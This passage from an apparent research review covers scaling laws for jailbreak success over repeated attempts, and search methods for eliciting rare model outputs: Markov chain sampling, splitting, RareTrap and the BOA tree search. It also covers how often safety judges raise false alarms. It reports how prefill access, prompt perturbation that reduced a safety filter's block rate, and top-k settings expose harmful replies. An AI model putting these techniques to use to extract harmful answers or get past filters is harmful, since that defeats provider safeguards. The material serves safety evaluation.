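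Their alternative also fits a Beta distribution to the success counts, but each new attempt goes to the request with the fewest successes, or to the least-attempted of these if there is a tie. This helps because the forecast of ASR@1000 depends heavily on whether a hard request has p = 0.001 or zero, and very little on whether an easy one has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75. In one simulation, half the requests had p = 0.3 and half were impossible. Spreading attempts evenly made the forecasts too high, because impossible requests could not be distinguished from hard ones. Concentrating attempts on the requests with the fewest successes corrected this much sooner.

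On recorded attempts at mathematics, programming and jailbreaking tasks, this approach forecast success at up to 1,000 attempts more accurately than straight-line fits, some of which predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues could not determine how much of the improvement on real data came from how they allocated attempts. With 10,000 recorded attempts per task, they could not check values of p below about 0.0001, and they note that leading developers need forecasts for attempt counts several orders of magnitude larger. Their method also assumes that p stays fixed for each request, so it does not cover attackers who learn from earlier replies.

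### Comparing attacks by computing cost

Two attacks can use the same number of attempts even when one needs far more computation to prepare each attempt. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) therefore compares attacks by the number of arithmetic operations they use. It covers four families: numerical optimization of the prompt, repeated refinement of the prompt by a model, selection among samples, and genetic search, which combines and mutates successful prompts. Prompting-based attacks tended to need the least computation for a given level of success, and optimization-based attacks needed more. Misinformation was usually easier to elicit than other harmful content.

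Wang and colleagues summarized each attack with a curve that rises quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. This looks different from a power law, but they plot a success score against the amount of computation, so the two results do not directly conflict. Computation is also only part of what matters to a provider. An attacker can prepare prompts on their own machines, where the provider has no control, but must send every attempt on a closed model through the provider's interface.

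*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compares the attacker's compute with the defender's. In one experiment, small Pythia models learned to classify spam and then trained on attacks designed to fool them. When attacker and defender both doubled their compute, the attacker gained ground at every model size tested. Spam classification is much simpler than refusing harmful requests, so this is weak evidence about chat assistants.

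### An exponential term under strong attacks

Two recent accounts challenge the Beta law. All three can be compared by defining the difficulty of a request as E = ln(1/p), so that p = 0.01 gives 4.6 and p = 0.0001 gives 9.2. After N attempts, the unanswered requests are roughly those with E above ln N. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests above a high difficulty E is proportional to e^(−αE), and setting E = ln N gives N^(−α). The accounts disagree about whether the share of very hard requests falls at that steady rate.

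Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, argue that a strong attack puts an upper limit on difficulty. Without an attack, some requests may be arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. A sufficiently strong attack raises p for every request to at least some minimum, p_min. For large N they derive

1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN), with μ = −ln(1 − p_min)

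The N^(−ν) part is a power law like the one above. The exponential part has little effect until N approaches 1/μ, which is close to 1/p_min, and then it dominates. Suppose an attack adds an independent 0.1% chance of success to every attempt in the example with α = 0.4 and β = 4. This lowers the unanswered share from 11% to 3.9% after 1,000 attempts, and from 4.2% to 0.0002% after 10,000.

They added text designed to weaken refusals to harmful requests, then sampled repeatedly. Under this attack, the success curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct clearly departed from a power law, while the curve for a stronger OpenAI model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly the same change from slow to fast growth in models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, with two attack methods and two sets of requests. GPT-Turbo-4.5 could still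 have an exponential term. If its p_min were one in a million, its curve would look like a power law until the number of attempts reached the hundreds of thousands.

They also offer a theory of how the minimum could arise, using a spin glass, a model from physics made of many interacting two-valued units. Possible replies form clusters, some labelled unsafe, and an attack acts like a magnetic field that pulls the model towards the unsafe ones. When the pull is weak, some requests stay almost perfectly safe and the average follows a power law, but when it is strong, every request has at least some minimum chance of an unsafe reply. The theory shows that a strong attack could produce this minimum, but the evidence that this happens in real models comes from the measured curves.

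### A drifting exponent

Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and the reason for the exponential term. He models refusal as a barrier that a reply has to cross, much as molecules need enough energy to react. He finds that the barrier's height, the difficulty E, roughly follows a normal distribution across requests, which makes p log-normal. A normal distribution has far fewer extreme values than the exponential tail of the Beta law, so requests become scarce faster as E increases. The exponent therefore keeps rising, roughly in proportion to ln N, and each tenfold increase in attempts succeeds on a larger fraction of the remaining requests than the one before.

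He tested this by attacking two Qwen models 10,000 times on each of 400 harmful requests. The table gives the exponent he measured for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at different points on the curve.

| Attempts | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, lenient judge | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, strict judge | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Log-normal fit, strict judge | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

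A tenfold increase in attempts would leave 47% of the remaining requests unanswered at an exponent of 0.33, and 13% at 0.89. A rising exponent at small N is not enough to reject the Beta law, because that law's exponent also rises before it settles at α. But it should settle once N is much larger than β, and β was never above about 16 in Feng and colleagues' fits, so the Beta law can't easily explain an exponent that is still climbing at 3,000 attempts.

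Biroli fitted each law to results from up to 100 versions of a request and extrapolated to 10,000. The log-normal law's estimate of the unanswered share was typically off by a factor of 1.04 to 1.23, depending on the model and judge. The Beta law was off by a factor of 1.25 to 1.94. The log-normal law also did better on requests left out of the fit. Its advantage is consistent with the bias that Feng and colleagues found in their own forecasts, since a law with a fixed exponent tends to underestimate success if the true exponent is rising.

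This is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it does not yet provide a way to forecast from few replies. The log-normal fits used 300 replies to each of the 100 versions of each request, or 12 million replies per model, three times as many as the 10,000-attempt run they predicted. The long runs varied requests by adding noise inside the model, so the text changes available to an outsider might give a different curve at large N. In a further test with 200 different requests and stricter judging, so many requests went unanswered in 1,950 attempts that all the laws did about equally well.

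Biroli attributes the exponential term to the effect seen in the four-request example. Every finite test set has a hardest request, and once all the others have been answered, the unanswered share can only fall exponentially. In his data for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the lenient judge's curve departed from the log-normal law after roughly 100 attempts. When he computed the curve for random subsets of the requests, it departed earlier for smaller subsets, as he would expect if the number of requests were the cause.

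However, false alarms may have partly caused the break in the lenient judge's curve, and adding more requests might not have removed it. For the 20 hardest requests, Biroli checked 97 replies that the lenient judge had flagged and the strict judge had not, and only two were harmful. False alarms give every request a minimum apparent p, which produces the same exponential term as a strong attack. The strict judge's curve had no clear break within 10,000 attempts.

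Biroli also has not shown that a small test set explains Halder and colleagues' results. He did not rerun their attacks, and he says his model does not cover attacks that improve a prompt step by step, including the two they used. The exponential term appeared only under attack, so false alarms alone would not easily explain their results unless the attack text made false alarms more common. Both sides could plausibly be right about different attacks.

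### Data that would separate the accounts

The existing tests are too small to settle this. The next table shows the unanswered share under three laws set to agree at 10 and 100 attempts. The first is the Beta example, the second is the same example with a 0.01% minimum chance of success, and the third is a log-normal law.

| Attempts | Beta | Beta with a minimum | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
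| 100 | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 10,000 | 4.2% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | under 0.0001% | 0.05% |

With 159 requests, the Beta law predicts that about seven will remain unanswered after 10,000 attempts each, the version with a minimum predicts two or three, and the log-normal law predicts one. Chance could easily hide the difference between the last two. With 5,000 requests, the predictions would be about 210, 80 and 40, which are easy to tell apart. Under the Beta law, a tester who stopped at the first success on each request would need an average of only about 700 attempts per request, or 3.5 million in total.

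The exponent's behaviour at large N would then help show which law holds, since it levels off under the Beta law, rises with the logarithm of N under the log-normal law, and rises in direct proportion to N once a minimum p dominates. Repeating the analysis on subsets of different sizes would show whether a sudden drop comes from the test set running out of requests, since such a drop should move to larger N as requests are added. If it stayed at the same N, a real minimum would be more likely, provided people had checked the successes on the hardest requests for false alarms. The test should use Halder and colleagues' attacks as well as random variation, and include at least one leading closed model.

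### What this means for a safe budget

A provider that limits attempts at a harmful request needs to know how many are safe. The dispute matters little if the provider wants nearly all requests to stay unanswered, because ASR@N can never exceed N times the average p, whatever the distribution of difficulty. If an attack succeeds on 0.04% of attempts, spread evenly over the requests, 100 attempts at each request can answer at most 4% of them. To guarantee an ASR@100 below 1% using this bound, a provider would need an average p below 0.01%. The bound can be far above the true ASR@N when a few easy requests account for most of the average, but it requires no assumption about very hard requests.

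The choice of law matters more when a provider already expects many requests to be answered and wants to know how many attempts the hardest ones will take. In the last table's example, 5% of requests are still unanswered after about 6,600 attempts under the Beta law, 3,100 with the added minimum, and 1,400 under the log-normal law. A provider with only 100 attempts per request could not tell which of these applied, so it is sensible to plan around the lowest figure. If p has a minimum, a limit of about 1/p_min attempts or more protects almost nothing, even if the curve looked reassuring at smaller N.

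A stronger attack shifts the whole distribution of difficulty, so the provider has to measure that distribution again. ASR@N is also an average over requests, so it can be low even when a dangerous request has a high p.

Biroli also concludes that, at the same average difficulty, a model whose requests vary widely in difficulty resists very large attacks better than one whose requests are all equally hard, but gives more answers to small attacks. Training for this variation makes sense only if the provider can ensure that the requests hardest to get answered are also the most dangerous.

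## Markov chains, splitting and tree search over outputs

The methods so far count each attempt as a success or a failure. A graded score also measures how close a failed attempt came, and a search can use it to decide what to try next. Plain repetition needs 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Under good conditions, a search guided by the score needs a number of attempts that grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Most of the methods below also need to restart a reply from the middle, which an ordinary chat interface does not allow.

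### What a graded score adds

In a harmless example from *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model with public weights, what "get sandbagged" means, and sampled 50 million replies of up to 50 tokens. The word "goblin" appeared in about one reply in 42,000 (p = 0.0000239). Someone who can only check whether each reply contains the word needs about 42,000 attempts on average to get it.

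Suppose a goblin reply always develops in three stages: the reply drifts into a story, a creature appears in the story, and the creature turns out to be a goblin. Suppose each stage has a 1 in 35 chance of happening once the one before it has. These stages are invented, but their combined probability of 1 in 35³, or about 1 in 43,000, roughly matches the measured rate. Let the score be the number of stages reached, from 0 to 3. A searcher who gets a story can keep it and rewrite only what follows, so each stage takes about 35 attempts, and all three take about 105.

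This works only if failures differ in score and the searcher can build on the better ones. Xun and colleagues argue that most behaviours of interest have no intermediate scores, since an agent either tries to hack a website or does not. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, and recommend replacing a property that is zero almost everywhere with a smoother one that correlates with it.

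### Metropolis-Hastings over text

Metropolis-Hastings is a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples from a difficult distribution by making random changes and accepting or refusing each by a fixed rule. For text, the usual target is

π(y) = p(y) exp(λ s(y)) / Z

Here p(y) is the model's probability for the reply y, s(y) is the reply's score, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. (The letter p alone still means the elicitation probability.) The number λ sets how much the score counts. At λ = 0 the target is the model's ordinary distribution, and a larger λ shifts weight to higher-scoring replies. Replies with equal scores keep their original relative probabilities, so the results still read like the model's own writing.

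Nobody can calculate Z, because it is a sum over every possible reply, but the method needs only ratios, in which Z cancels. Dorman and colleagues use a version from physics that regenerates the end of a sequence. Starting from a reply y of L tokens, a step goes as follows:

1. Pick one of the L token positions at random, keep the text a before it, and discard the rest, b.
2. Have the model continue from a. This gives a new ending b′ and a new reply y′ with L′ tokens.
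3. Move to y′ with probability A. Otherwise stay at y and count it again.

The acceptance probability is

A = min(1, [π(y′) q(y | y′)] / [π(y) q(y′ | y)])

where q(y′ | y) is the probability of proposing y′ from y. This rule balances the traffic between any two replies once the chain has reached the target distribution, so the chain stays there. To work out the ratio, split each reply's probability at the cut, so that p(y) = p(a) p(b | a). The chance of proposing y′ is 1/L for the cut times p(b′ | a) for the new ending. The reverse move has a chance of 1/L′ times p(b | a). Then

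[p(a) p(b′ | a) exp(λs′) × p(b | a)/L′] / [p(a) p(b | a) exp(λs) × p(b′ | a)/L] = exp(λ(s′ − s)) × L/L′

where s and s′ are the two scores. All the model's probabilities cancel, because the same model defines the target and writes the proposals. What remains is

A = min(1, exp(λ(s′ − s)) L/L′)

The searcher therefore needs only the two scores and the two lengths. With λ = 2 and a reply that grows from 40 tokens to 50, the chain always accepts a rise in score from 1 to 2, and accepts a fall from 1 to 0 in 11% of cases.

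In the goblin example, setting λ to ln 35 (about 3.6) offsets the 1 in 35 chance of each stage. The four scores then have nearly equal weight in the target, and a chain that has settled spends about a quarter of its time on goblin replies. Reaching the first goblin takes more than the ideal 105 attempts because the chain often cuts in the wrong place. If a third of the cuts fall at the start of each stage and λ is so high that the chain practically never accepts a lower score, reaching the first goblin takes about 310 steps on average. With a less convenient score, though, a chain with a very high λ can get stuck on a reply that it could improve only by first making it worse. Dorman and colleagues raise λ gradually, in ten increments, so that the chain starts each one close to its target.

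The sampler must also sometimes cut before the first token and regenerate the whole reply. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) prove in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* that a related sampler converges if it always has some chance of starting over. Dorman and colleagues note that their sampler never changes the first token. This matters little for a children's story, but a chain that starts with a refusal could be slow to move away from it, because safety training depends so much on the opening of a reply.

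The experiments used TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories, and looked for continuations that were unusually hard to read. All continuations had 100 tokens, so the length term dropped out. The experiments generated over 400 million tokens with the chain and a similar number by ordinary sampling. The chain reached readability scores orders of magnitude rarer than any that ordinary sampling could measure, although the estimates for the rarest scores might still change substantially with more steps.

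Many of the highest-scoring texts repeated one syllable dozens of times instead of being difficult prose, and the readability formula treated the repetition as a very long word. A search for harmful answers has the same weakness, because it will find whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not it is usable.

### Power sampling

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) run a similar chain without any outside score. Their target is proportional to p(y)^α, which is the target above with s(y) = log p(y) and λ = α − 1. When α is above 1, replies that were already likely become more likely.

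Lowering the temperature has a different effect, because it sharpens each token's distribution without accounting for what can follow. Suppose a model has three possible replies, "red fox" with probability 0.44 and "grey wolf" and "grey seal" with 0.28 each. Squaring and rescaling these probabilities (α = 2) raises the probability of "red fox" to 0.55. Halving the temperature instead squares and rescales the probabilities of the first word, 0.44 for "red" and 0.56 for "grey", which lowers the probability of "red fox" to 0.38.

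With α = 4, power sampling raised the share of competition mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved from 49.6% to 74.8%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5%. Lowering the temperature alone reached 69.0%, so the chain added about six percentage points. Power sampling generated about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Karan and Du warn that the number of steps such chains need can grow exponentially with the length of the text. To avoid this, they build each reply in blocks of 192 tokens and run ten steps after adding each block. They also propose new endings at a lower temperature than the target uses, so the model's probabilities no longer cancel and the method needs log probabilities.

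Power sampling probably won't help extract answers that a model refuses to give. Refusals are the most likely replies to a harmful request, so raising α should make them more common, while an α below 1 would mostly favour incoherent text. The result is still relevant because it shows that a Markov chain can improve replies of several hundred tokens with a moderate amount of compute.

### Interfaces that return only whole replies

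An ordinary chat interface returns only complete replies. The searcher cannot keep the first half of a reply and ask for a new ending, so every proposal must be a fresh reply. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues call this proposal "Restart". Because there is no cut, the length term disappears and the acceptance probability becomes min(1, exp(λ(s′ − s))).

Each proposal is now an independent draw from the model. It succeeds with probability p regardless of the chain's current reply, λ or the score, so the first success takes 1/p proposals on average, as in rejection sampling. The acceptance rule only decides which of the replies already drawn to keep. In the goblin example, the searcher again needs 42,000 attempts on average, because a reply that contains a story doesn't make the next one more likely to succeed.

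The acceptance rule in Dorman and colleagues' approach uses no token probabilities, but each proposal continues from a cut inside the reply. The interface must therefore offer prefill or something equivalent, and not every provider does. Dorman and colleagues write that the approach needs only completions, so outside researchers could use it through standard interfaces, but this is true only where the interface lets them continue a partial reply.

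The limit applies to a fixed input, but a customer of a closed model can edit the input. Similar inputs may produce similar replies, so a search can keep an input whose reply came close to the target and change it slightly.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Splitting reaches a rare event through a series of milder ones. Suppose the event is a score of at least b_6, and let b_1 to b_5 be lower thresholds in rising order. A sample that reaches one threshold has also reached all the lower ones, so

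P(s ≥ b_6) = P(s ≥ b_1) × P(s ≥ b_2 | s ≥ b_1) × … × P(s ≥ b_6 | s ≥ b_5)

If each of the six factors is one in ten, the event has a probability of one in a million.

In a common version, the searcher draws 1,000 samples and sets the threshold b_1 to the score of the 100th best. Each of the best 100 starts a short Markov chain that rejects any move to a score below b_1. Together the chains add 900 samples, bringing the set back to 1,000. The best 100 of that set then determine b_2, and so on.

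Six sets take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 queries, and the last set should contain about 100 successes. If the 5,500 samples were independent, they would have a 0.55% chance of containing at least one success. The 100 successes are less varied than independent ones would be, because samples from the same chain resemble each other.

If a defender cuts p a hundredfold, plain repetition takes a hundred times as long, but splitting needs only two more sets, or 1,800 more queries, provided the score still rises in usable steps. But if 95% of replies are refusals and all of them score zero, the best tenth includes some refusals, and picking among those is no better than chance.

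Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply splitting by varying the prompt. Their method, RareTrap, requires only the ability to send prompts to the target model and read its replies. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt with a fixed formula. The formula relies on a second model with public weights, usually a small one, whose internal representation of its vocabulary determines which tokens are near each other. A small change in the numbers therefore tends to change only some of the tokens, or swap them for nearby ones. The chains move by changing the numbers, and a new prompt is kept only if its reply passes the current threshold.

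They looked for very long replies and, on models with public weights, for very repetitive ones. Both behaviours waste computing power and have an obvious graded score. RareTrap found them in all ten open models, with estimated probabilities from 0.04% to 100%. Of the two closed models, it tested only for long replies:

| Closed model and reasoning setting | Length sought, in tokens | Estimated probability | Queries |
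|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 0.023% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 1.3% | 1,900 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the high setting, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. About a third of the last 1,000 prompts produced full-length replies. At the estimated probability, 3,700 unguided prompts would have produced about one such reply. GPT-5.4 usually reached the limit by using all its tokens on hidden reasoning, so it returned no visible text.

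The search also moved toward prompts that the provider's safety filter was less likely to block, though it wasn't designed to. The filter blocked 73% of the original prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only about 30% by the fourth level, presumably because a blocked prompt cannot produce a long reply. Using any other score that falls when a prompt is blocked should have the same effect.

These results show that splitting can work on closed models when the score is as easy to measure as length. They do not show that it can extract harmful answers, since the search may have little to distinguish one refusal from another. The probabilities apply only to RareTrap's artificial prompts, and changing the model behind the formula altered some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues checked four of their open-model estimates against ordinary sampling and found good agreement, but make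 no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

### Splitting while the model writes

Sequential Monte Carlo applies a similar idea to unfinished replies. The program writes many replies in parallel, one token at a time, and regularly drops the weak ones and copies the promising ones. Promising replies are hard to identify at this stage because most tests apply only to a finished reply.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a small network, the twist function, to fill this gap. For a pass-or-fail test, the ideal twist function gives the probability that a reply with a given beginning will pass. In the invented goblin example, this probability would be 1 in 43,000 at the start, 1 in 1,225 once a story has begun and 1 in 35 once a creature has appeared. With the ideal twist function, the program could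 choose each token so that every reply passed.

Zhao and colleagues report that the method worked for sampling undesirable text from a pretrained model. It needs an interface that can continue many partial replies, and its more efficient form also needs next-token probabilities. Training the twist function requires examples of success or at least a graded score, so some of the work of finding rare outputs has to be done before or during training.

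### Tree search and the jailbreak oracle

In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) search the tree of possible replies directly. Their "jailbreak oracle" determines whether, for a given model, request, sampler and judge, there is a harmful reply whose probability exceeds a threshold. Any long reply has a tiny probability, so the threshold depends on length. For a reply of n tokens, the threshold is ε times the average probability of the first n tokens of a reply, which they estimate from harmless requests.

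The oracle's threshold, ε, compares one exact reply with another, so by the paper's own definition it is wrong to describe ε = 0.0001 as covering harmful replies that might appear once in 10,000 generations. Even a typical long reply almost never recurs word for word. How often harmful replies appear depends on their total probability, p, which the oracle does not measure. A model could have a harmful reply above the threshold and still almost never produce harmful output. It could also produce harmful output fairly often through a very large number of different replies, each below the threshold.

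The program BOA first draws ten ordinary samples, because some requests need no search. If none succeeds, it keeps a queue of partial replies and takes the most promising one, adds each permitted next token in turn, and drops any branch that falls below the threshold. BOA rates a branch by having the model complete it several times and averaging a judge's scores for the completions. Near the start of a reply, it tries the permitted tokens evenly instead of by probability, because following the probabilities would usually lead back to a refusal.

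Lin and colleagues tested eight models with public weights on 128 harmful requests, with ten minutes of search for each. They also ran ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | BOA |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
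| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The search raised the count for Llama 3.1 8B from 15 requests to 31 and added nine for Qwen 3, but it added only three to five for the other six models. Some of these models date from 2023 and 2024, and none is close to the leading models of 2026. Many searches ran out of time before reaching an answer, including 70% of those on Llama 3.1 8B, so more harmful replies may exist above the threshold.

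BOA also found many harmful replies that a single-reply test missed. Prompts from one published attack succeeded on 13.3% of requests when Qwen 3 always chose its most likely token, but BOA found harmful replies to 46.9% of the same prompts. It found none in a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations as it learns. With different sampler settings, it found harmful replies to only three requests.

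### How sampler settings change the tree

Two common settings limit which tokens a sampler may choose. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9, and discards the rest. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, whatever their probabilities.

On Llama 3.1 8B, BOA found harmful replies to 24% of the requests under the default top-p settings and to more than 90% under top-k, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. For 30 of the 128 requests, it found no harmful reply under the default settings but did under others. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training has overfitted to the default settings.

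The sampling rules themselves explain part of the difference. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 97%. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 discards every other token, so the reply always starts as a refusal. Top-k sampling with k = 5 keeps four other openings, which the search can follow even though a random draw would rarely pick them. The 90% figure therefore shows that harmful branches exist under top-k, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary users would reach them.

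The result still matters for defence, because repeated sampling cannot produce a reply that the sampler's settings rule out. This protection disappears if users can change those settings. A safety test run under one setting also may not reliably predict how the model behaves under another.

### Access and evidence

The methods differ most in what they require from the interface. The table covers only the studies described above.

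| Method | Access needed | Tested on models with public weights | Tested on closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings with new endings (Dorman and colleagues) | Continue from a partial reply | Hard-to-read and very likely or unlikely text, one tiny model | No |
| Power sampling (Karan and Du) | Continue from a partial reply; log probabilities | Reasoning and general helpfulness, three small models | No |
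| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (Zhao and colleagues) | Continue from a partial reply; usually token probabilities; a trained twist function | Undesirable text, among other tasks | No |
| Tree search (Lin and colleagues) | Continue from a partial reply; probabilities of all permitted next tokens | Harmful requests, eight models | No |
| Splitting through the prompt (Eshra and colleagues) | Send prompts and read replies | Long and repetitive replies, ten models | Long replies, two models |

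Tree search is the only one of these methods with direct evidence on harmful requests, and it needs the most detailed access. If an interface showed the probabilities of only a few top tokens, the search would cover only part of the tree. Splitting through the prompt needs the least access, but its results on closed models are for a behaviour that developers do not train models to refuse.

### What faithful rare samples cost

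A provider studying its own model has full access to it, but may need multiple examples of a failure, in the proportions in which the model would produce them. Rejection sampling provides these exactly, but takes an average of 1/p attempts per example, where p is the probability that an attempt produces the failure. PosteriorBench, a benchmark that Xun and colleagues published in November 2026, tests whether methods that use less compute can come close to the same distribution.

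The "sandbagged" question was one of 20 real user prompts. They sampled a billion replies to these prompts in total, all from the same small model, and labelled the replies for seven behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing, Chinese characters or a mention of goblins. They then chose 21 pairs of prompt and behaviour, with p between about 0.00001 and 0.1.

Each method had to produce a sampler that showed the behaviour in at least 10% of its replies, at no more than twice the normal cost per reply. Xun and colleagues compared the sampler's replies that showed the behaviour with those among the model's billion replies that did, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. One direction penalizes a sampler for missing kinds of reply that the model would give, and the other for producing replies that the model would rarely give.

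No method in the benchmark produced realistic successes with few model calls. The methods that needed the fewest calls added written instructions to the prompt or a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. They stopped improving after about 100,000 calls, when their successes were still very different from real ones. Fine-tuning the model on successes from rejection sampling caught up after about a million calls and kept improving. None of the five more elaborate training methods clearly beat this fine-tuning. One of the five learns a twist function, but the benchmark used that function without copying and dropping partial replies.

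When the target was swearing in reply to the "sandbagged" prompt, fine-tuning took 3.7 million calls and reached divergences of 3.1 and 4.3 nats. Choosing among many written instructions took 19,000 calls, but both divergences stayed at about 25 nats, so the sampler typically made a real swearing reply tens of billions of times less likely than it should have been.

Fine-tuning takes many calls because it depends on the rare examples it is supposed to replace. A budget of a million calls leaves 750,000 for drawing replies, which would produce only about 18 goblins for the "sandbagged" prompt.

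Outsiders would also have more difficulty with the methods that use less compute. The best rule for choosing between instructions needs log probabilities, because it compares the probability of each successful reply with and without the instruction. Choosing the instruction with the most successes requires only the replies, but it gave the least faithful samples of the rules tested on all 108 pairs with enough data.

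The main benchmark uses a very small model and short replies, but further tests gave similar results. The low-compute methods also had high divergences on Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which have at least about 30 times as many parameters. In full-length replies to a question about succeeding in life, the small model directly encouraged suicide about once in 4,500 replies. Explicitly instructing it to encourage suicide still never produced a sampler that reached the 10% requirement.

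The benchmark gives methods only yes-or-no labels, so it does not test how well Metropolis-Hastings, splitting or tree search would do with a graded score. Xun and colleagues left out a 2026 version of twisted sequential Monte Carlo that targets progressively higher classifier scores. They reason that such a score would need careful design for each behaviour.

High divergence matters less to an attacker, who may need only one usable answer, even if the model would rarely have phrased it that way. The provider needs faithful samples, and collecting 250 real goblin replies to the "sandbagged" prompt by rejection sampling takes about ten million calls.

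## Telling a harmful answer from a false alarm

An attacker who needs only one usable answer still has to recognise it among thousands of refusals. Repeated sampling and guided search both keep any reply the judge accepts, even if it is harmless or useless.

### The first flagged reply

Suppose for now that the judge flags every harmful reply, and let f be its false positive rate, the chance that it flags a harmless one. If an attempt produces a harmful reply with probability p, it produces a false alarm with probability f(1 − p), so the chance of a flag on any attempt is s = p + f(1 − p).

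As in the fruit example, the chance of ending up with a particular kind of reply is its probability on one attempt divided by the chance that the judge accepts an attempt, which is now s:

P(first flagged reply is harmful) = p/s = p / [p + f(1 − p)]

If one reply in 10,000 is harmful (p = 0.0001) and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 (f = 0.001), only 9.1% of flagged replies are harmful, even when the judge catches every harmful one. The model gives 9,999 harmless replies for each harmful one, so there are about ten false alarms for each real success.

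More attempts cannot raise this figure. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) explains that, with unlimited resampling, the accuracy of an accepted answer approaches the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar (2026) derives an exact formula for N attempts in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*. In this example, the formula is (p/s)[1 − (1 − s)^N], which is used in the table.

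| Attempts | Chance that the model gives a harmful reply | Chance of at least one flag | Chance that the attacker stops at a harmful reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 67% | 6.1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

With 100 attempts, an attacker using an imperfect judge does almost as well as one using a perfect judge. An attacker prepared to make 10,000 attempts would probably get a harmful reply eventually, but usually stops at a false alarm long before that.

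A safety test that counts any flag as a success would report a success rate of nearly 100% after 10,000 attempts, when the true rate is 63%. It would do the same for a request that the model never answers. In a similar example from Nguyen and colleagues, a judge with a 1% false positive rate checks 50 attempts per request and counts 39.5% of requests as answered, even though none of the replies is harmful.

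The flags are still useful to someone who can check them. An expert who read only the flagged replies would need to read 11 on average to find a harmful one, instead of reading 10,000.

### How often judges are wrong

False alarms matter most on the hardest requests. In the earlier test set with p equal to 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, a judge with f = 0.001 would have about 99%, 91%, 50% and 9% of its first flags correct. Successes are therefore least reliable on the last requests to be answered, which determine the shape of ASR@N at large N.

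Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, sampled programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then used a larger set to find false positives, meaning incorrect programs that had passed. The share of false positives rose with the number of attempts, because the easy tasks had already been solved. In mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between automatic and manual grading that persisted at different sample sizes, and more false positives on harder benchmarks.

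The false positive rate, f, also depends on the kind of reply. The judges chosen for *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones. The benchmark uses adversarial prompts, which often produce disguised or fictional text that is hard to judge, whereas most replies in a long sampling run are probably plain refusals. If the 37.9% rate applied to every safe reply, the first flag would come within three attempts on average and almost never be real. If instead only one reply in 100 is hard to judge and the judge never flags a refusal, f is about 0.4%, and with p = 0.0001 and the same rate of misses, about 2% of first flags are real.

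A second judge may not help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judge programs with human labels on replies from four open models and found that the judges' accuracy was close to chance. Judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously. The people had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, so the test left out the easy refusals and probably understates how well judges do on ordinary output. It is still a fair test of using one judge to check another's flags.

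Iyengar found a similar problem in mathematics, where a third of the wrong answers to one benchmark were each accepted as correct by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote over several judgements lowers the precision that unlimited sampling can reach if the vote raises the ratio of false acceptances to true ones. This happened on the mathematics benchmark but not on a set of science questions.

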